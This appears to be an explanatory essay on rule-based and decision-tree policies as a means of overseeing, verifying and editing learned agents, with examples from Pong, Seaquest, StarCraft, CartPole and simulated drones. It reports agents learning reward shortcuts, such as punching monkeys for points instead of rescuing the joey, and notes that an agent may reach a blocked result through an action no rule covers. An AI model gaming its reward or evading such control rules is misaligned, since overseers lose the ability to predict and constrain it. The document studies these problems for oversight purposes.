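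Readable rules matter most when an agent acts too fast for an overseer to follow. *Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game* (2023) describes an evolved fuzzy controller for small battles in the computer game StarCraft II. The controller issues more than 70 commands a second, so nobody could approve each one. A program can print a reason for any command, for example that a marine gives a target very high priority because the target's health is very low and no other marine is attacking it. But an overseer will mostly read such reasons afterwards. To predict what the controller will do in the next battle, the overseer has to know the rules in advance, which is feasible here because there are only 150 of them, in small tables with two inputs each.

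### A fault in Pong

Researchers have for years trained agents on the Atari game Pong, in which two paddles hit a ball back and forth and the computer moves the opponent's paddle. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, found a fault in these agents by reading a policy. Their own agents take a list of objects as input, as those of Grandien and colleagues do, and choose moves with a decision tree that VIPER distils from a small network.

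The tree's path for one state shows that the agent chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. This works because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball with a short delay, so the heights of that paddle and the ball have a correlation above 0.99. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide.

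Delfosse and colleagues then changed the game to test this reading. In one version the opponent is invisible but still plays, and in another it stops moving after it returns the ball. With the opponent invisible, the scores of both the agents and ordinary networks trained on screen images fell to the level of random play. Importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affect a network's choice, had not revealed this weakness, because they marked the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for a sensible player.

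The researchers saw from the tree which test to run, and that test exposed the same weakness in undistilled networks. But the tree had the fault too, so a readable form doesn't stop an agent from learning a shortcut. Spotting the fault also required knowing that a Pong player should watch the ball. In a less familiar task, a rule about the wrong object might look reasonable.

To repair the agent, Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from the list of objects and trained again. The new agent played well whether or not the opponent was visible.

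### Changing a rule

The Pong fault can also be fixed without retraining. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* presents INTERPRETER, a method that distils a network into a short Python program. One of the six tests in its Pong program used the opponent's vertical position. After the researchers replaced this with the ball's vertical position, the program did as well as before in the normal game and no longer failed when the opponent stopped moving.

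In another game, Seaquest, the player steers a submarine and should bring divers back to the surface, but the agents earned points for shooting enemies and none for saving divers. The researchers added one line at the top of a 32-node program that sends the submarine up when the program registers a diver. The agent then saved at least one diver in 98.5 per cent of cases, up from 18.6 per cent. A line in that position overrides everything below it whenever its condition holds, including any rule for dodging enemies, so an overseer would need to test such an edit for side effects.

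How safely someone can edit a rule depends on how the rules combine. In a tree, changing a leaf's action changes the policy only in the states that reach that leaf. In an ordered list, changing a rule's action affects only states that no earlier rule catches. In a weighted vote, the effects are harder to limit.

Suppose an XCS rule, A, recommends "down" on two tiles, with a prediction of 0.80 and a fitness of 0.6. On the first tile, A is the only rule for "down", and the estimate for "right" is 0.70. On the second, rule B also recommends "down", with a prediction of 0.90 and a fitness of 0.4, and the estimate for "right" is 0.75. The agent goes down on both tiles, because the estimate for "down" on the second is

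(0.80 × 0.6 + 0.90 × 0.4) / (0.6 + 0.4) = 0.84

An overseer who wants the agent to go right on the first tile lowers A's prediction to 0.60. This works, but the estimate for "down" on the second tile falls to 0.72, so the agent now goes right there as well. If XCS is still learning, the edit also changes the targets for the moves that lead to these tiles, and later updates will pull A's prediction back towards the observed returns.

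Fuzzy rules have a similar problem when they share words. *Formal verification of Fuzzy-based XAI for Strategic Combat Game* tests an evolved controller against safety requirements, using software to search for violations. One requirement was that the medical aircraft should give very low priority, below 0.25, to a healthy marine who is not under attack. The software found a case with a priority of 0.30. A single rule caused this, and the researchers changed its output from "low" to "very low".

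Under another requirement, a tank must not fire near a badly wounded marine unless the shot would do very high damage to the enemy. The software found a forbidden shot with a priority of 0.55, just above the firing threshold of 0.50. This time the researchers lowered the output values in the part of the controller that rates how safe a shot is, until the requirement held. This change affects every rule that uses those values, so the tank may also hold its fire in situations the requirement doesn't cover. A third requirement, on how marines share out their targets, held without edits.

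### Why trees are cheaper to check

A proof that a controller never takes a certain action in certain states has to cover all of those states. For a single decision, this is easy with a tree because its leaves divide the states into separate boxes. A program checks each leaf to see whether it has the forbidden action and overlaps with those states, so a tree with 1,801 leaves needs at most 1,801 checks.

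In a network like the FrozenLake example, each hidden unit is either active or outputs zero, so n units have up to 2ⁿ combinations, or about 10³⁰ for 100 units. Verification tools can rule out most combinations without examining each one, but no known method is fast for every network.

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) made this comparison precise for models with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. In the table, "fast" means the time grows only polynomially with the model's size. The other entries are classes of problems for which no fast method is known, and most computer scientists believe none exists.

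| Question about a decision | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| What is the smallest change to the input that would alter it? | fast | NP-complete |
| Do these particular inputs settle it, whatever the others are? | fast | coNP-complete |
| If some inputs are fixed, how many completions give "yes"? | fast | #P-complete |
| What is the smallest set of inputs that settles it? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

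For the first question, a program can work upwards from the leaves of the tree. It gives a leaf 0 if the leaf's decision differs from the current one and infinity if it doesn't. At each test, it takes the smaller of two numbers: the value of the branch that the input follows, and 1 plus the value of the other branch. The value at the top of the tree is the answer, and the program visits each test only once. The question in the last row is hard even for trees, but the version for networks is in a class that is probably harder still.

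Rule sets don't automatically share this advantage. *Explaining Decisions in ML Models* (2024) proves that several questions of this kind are hard for both ordered and unordered rules, even when every rule is short. Rules can overlap, so a program can't treat them as separate regions of the input space. Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, found that the questions are also hard for models that decide by a majority or weighted vote, even if every voting model is tiny, although a vote among only a few trees remains manageable. The questions are probably also hard for an XCS population with hundreds of overlapping rules.

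These results describe the worst case as models grow. They hardly matter for a policy of 20 rules, and Siboni and colleagues audited each of their evolved programs in a fraction of a second.

### Proofs that cover many steps

Barceló and colleagues consider one decision at a time, but a controller's action changes the state it faces next. A safety proof for a whole episode therefore has to follow every state that the controller could reach. König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, do this for trees that balance the pole in CartPole:

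1. The program draws a box around all possible starting states.
2. It cuts the box along the tree's boundaries, so that each piece has only one action.
3. It uses the equations of the task to move each piece forward by one step, and draws a new box around the result.
4. If no box touches an unsafe state, it returns to step 2 with the new boxes.

Because the new boxes are slightly larger than they need to be, a "safe" verdict is a proof, though an "unsafe" verdict can be a false alarm.

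König and colleagues checked six trees that had each averaged at least 490 out of 500 in tests. They could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and for one the proof stopped after 27 steps. They found real episodes in which two of the trees fail. One of them failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starts, so a test of 1,000 episodes would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of revealing the fault. A ten-step proof like the one for VIPER's tree would also miss it, because all six trees pass for ten steps.

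The failures are useful for training. VESPA traces each violation back to earlier states and trains the tree further from there. On CartPole, this raised the average proof length from 64 steps to at least 93, but the average return fell from 496 to 423. Most runs ended because the checker ran out of memory, even though CartPole has only four state variables.

On a version of MountainCar with an adjustable push, none of the 12 original trees provably reached the goal within 200 steps from every start. After up to five rounds of further training with counterexamples, the tree provably did so in 53 of 60 runs. Extra training without the counterexamples achieved this in 46 of 60 runs, so much of the gain came from repeated training and checking. König and colleagues make no assumption about where the first tree comes from, so it could be evolved.

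Rules make some proofs easier, but researchers can also verify neural networks directly. *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems* (2026) tests its methods on neural controllers for a simplified car with four state variables and an aircraft with six.

Rules described as verifiable may not have been verified. *An Interpretable Fuzzy Tree for Turbofan Remaining Useful Life* (2026) describes 333 fuzzy rules that estimate how long a jet engine will last. The paper argues that software could prove certain properties of these rules, but states that the researchers haven't run such software.

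### Checking a team of drones

*Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, by Ahmad Farooq and Kamran Iqbal, is the most detailed attempt to use trees to check networks. Simulated drones have up to 200 steps to capture three stationary targets on a 20×20 grid. Each drone sees only its surroundings and can send nearby drones one of 128 messages, whose meanings emerged during training.

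Farooq and Iqbal recorded 100,000 of the networks' decisions and fitted a decision tree for each drone. Using only the 14 numbers that a drone observes, the trees matched the networks in 78.2 per cent of new cases. They then designed 50 more informative inputs, such as the distance to the nearest target, and agreement rose to 97.9 per cent. These trees are up to 15 questions deep and have about 1,800 leaves each. Allowing 20 questions raised agreement to only 98.3 per cent but increased the number of leaves to about 4,200.

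At ten seconds per leaf, a person would need five hours to read one of the smaller trees and nearly 12 hours for one of the larger ones. Farooq and Iqbal suggest that auditors read extracts of 8 to 15 nodes that lead to leaves where collisions are likely. An extract can explain one kind of dangerous move, but only a check of the whole tree can show that there are no others.

For that check, they translated the trees into a model for PRISM, a program that calculates the probabilities of events in systems with random elements. Five drones have too many joint states to check directly, so for collisions PRISM examines each of the ten pairs separately and replaces the other drones with statistics from recorded episodes. If all ten probabilities are right, their sum can't understate the total collision risk. The whole check took 52 minutes for five drones and almost four hours for seven.

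The team met 16 of 18 requirements, including all five on safety. It failed to capture all the targets often enough, and the drones did not specialise in different roles as much as required. Farooq and Iqbal also ran the original networks for 10,000 simulated episodes to see whether the results agreed:

| Event | Requirement | Trees, calculated | Networks, simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
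| Crossing the boundary | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Keeping a minimum distance throughout | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| Capturing all three targets | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Coordinated capture | at least 75% | 82.4% | 86.1% |

The safety figures are close, and the teamwork figures differ by about four percentage points. The calculated figures are not strict guarantees even for the trees, because they rely on estimated behaviour for the other drones. The model also adds some random actions to represent the trees' copying errors. Farooq and Iqbal say they don't claim a provable upper limit on the risk.

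### Four different actions per episode

A fidelity of 97.9 per cent sounds high, but it means that tree and network disagree in 2.1 per cent of states. Over 200 steps, the expected number of disagreements for one drone is

200 × 0.021 = 4.2

If the disagreements are independent, the chance of an episode with none is

0.979²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.014

or 1.4 per cent. The deeper tree, with its 4,200 leaves, raises this only to about 3 per cent. A team of five drones makes 1,000 decisions in a full episode, so there will be about 21 disagreements, and an episode without any is practically impossible.

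The disagreements are not fully independent. Farooq and Iqbal found that 68 per cent of them occur where a drone has at least three neighbours in range, so some episodes will have many and others few. Only 7 per cent occur within two cells of another drone, where a wrong move could cause a collision, which probably explains why the safety figures agree so well. But with 21 disagreements per full episode, about 1.5 still occur this close to another drone, where they matter most.

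Farooq and Iqbal also give a worst-case bound. If the tree reaches a bad outcome with probability p and disagrees with the network at a rate ε, then over H steps

risk for the network ≤ p + H × ε

With their figures, the upper bound on the risk is 0.003 + 4.2, or about 420 per cent, which is uninformative because no risk can exceed 100 per cent. Guaranteeing a collision risk below 1 per cent in this way would require fidelity of about 99.9965 per cent. Confirming that rate would take some 86,000 test states with no disagreements, but the researchers tested 20,000.

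A proof about the tree therefore guarantees nothing about a network that still flies the drones, because one different action can cause a collision that the tree avoids. The good evidence about the network comes from the 10,000 simulated episodes, which the researchers could have run without the tree. The tree can still help researchers choose where to test the network, and PRISM can recalculate the risks for new starting positions without repeating the distillation.

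If the trees control the drones instead, the calculation applies to the controller in use, within the limits of the model. According to the table, the team would then capture all three targets in about 44 per cent of episodes, down from 48. An operator can decide whether a controller that is easier to check is worth that loss.

### What the rules leave out

Rules show what an agent does, but not why training favoured it. In the Atari game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo should climb to the top floor to rescue her joey. Delfosse and colleagues found that agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch monkeys. The policy reveals this behaviour but not the reason for it, which is that punching monkeys earns more points than the rescue. If an overseer edited only the rules, the next round of training would bring the behaviour back. The researchers instead added a reward for approaching the joey,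 and the agent then completed the level.

The inputs to the rules may also come from an opaque detector, which lowered scores in the tests by Grandien and colleagues. Delfosse and colleagues simulated a detector that missed 5 per cent of objects and misplaced the rest by a few pixels. Agents that chose their moves with networks still learned comparable policies in every game except Kangaroo, but this doesn't show that short rules would cope as well. In the drone trees, a question can refer to a message code whose meaning a reader can't look up.

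Rules can't refer to anything the inputs omit. If the list of objects in Seaquest leaves out the oxygen gauge, no rule can make the submarine surface because its oxygen is low. A reader may at least notice that oxygen appears nowhere in the rules, which would be harder to see in a network's weights.

### Designing a policy for oversight

The main reason to deploy the rules themselves, instead of keeping them as a description of a network, is that the rules and the network can behave differently. The same reason applies to deploying a shortened rule set instead of using it to describe the full one, since compaction made two of Bishop and Gallagher's FrozenLake policies fail.

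Fixing a size limit before the search starts also makes sense. If reviewers have an hour for each version and need a minute per rule, the limit is about 60 rules. An evolutionary search can enforce this limit exactly, as BASIL does. The limit should cover the numbers in each rule and the definitions of any special words, because definitions slowed readers more than extra lines did in experiments by Lage and colleagues.

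Every policy needs a defined action for states that no rule covers. The three-rule fuzzy policy for MountainCar had none, although it never needed one in training. The right default depends on the machine, since stopping is safe for a rolling mill but not for an aircraft. The program should alert a person when it uses the default. It should also check for progress, since a default would not have helped the steel-rolling controller that got stuck.

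A log should record which rules fired and, if they vote, their weights. It should also record every edit and the test that exposed the fault. One such test is Pong with a motionless opponent. Rerunning it after each change would show whether the agent had gone back to tracking the opponent's paddle.

Approval applies only to the version that people reviewed, and some evolved policies keep changing after that. *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (Gordon, 2011) describes agents that keep evolving their plans during use and recheck them after changes. In one example, a planetary rover must never deliver samples while the lander is transmitting to Earth. Gordon proved that certain kinds of change can't break such requirements, so the agent can skip the check after making them. After other changes, the agent rechecks only the affected parts, which in one comparison was up to half a billion times faster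 than checking everything from scratch.

*How to Evolve Safe Control Strategies* (Greenwood and Song, 2002) proposes a stricter arrangement for spacecraft. An evolutionary algorithm writes new control strategies during the mission, and the spacecraft runs only those that pass a proof tool's safety check. The two-page proposal includes no experiment, and the check covers only the requirements that someone has thought to write down.

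The last precaution is a fallback that takes over when the main controller is about to break a limit. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) describes the basis for one in a simulated car, where a neural network chooses between braking, idling and accelerating. The researchers used KeYmaera X, a tool for proving properties of software-controlled machines, to prove that a simple controller model keeps a safe distance from the car in front. They used this model to derive a formula that can check the network's choices and override unsafe ones.

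This avoids the fidelity gap, because the rules only have to recognise and replace unsafe choices, not describe the network. The guarantee then holds whatever the network does, as long as the sensors work and the car behaves as the model assumes. People wrote these rules, but evolution could search for similar ones and a proof tool could reject those that fail. Engineers should test a fallback from the states in which it will take over, because one that can balance an upright pole may be useless if it gets control only when the pole is already falling.

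### Where rules fit

Rules are most useful for controllers with a few named inputs, well-understood physics and a short list of outcomes to prevent, such as those for pumps, rolling mills and landing craft. Rules can also serve as safety monitors for much larger neural systems, since recognising danger may take far fewer rules than doing the whole job well. A car's safety monitor, for example, needs the distance to the car in front and the speeds of both cars, but not a route to the destination.

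Rule-based policies are a poor fit for general language-model agents, which read web pages and messages and act by writing text or code. These agents have no short list of named inputs. No equations predict how websites and people will respond, so a proof like those for CartPole can't be constructed. Over a task of several hundred steps, a tree with 97.9 per cent fidelity would almost certainly choose a different action from the agent at some point.

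Rules can restrict actions with clearly defined parts. A program can block every payment above a set amount, or every attempt to delete files outside one folder, without information about the agent's reasons. This can prevent some harm, but it doesn't help an overseer predict what the agent will try next. The agent may also reach the same result through an action that no rule covers.
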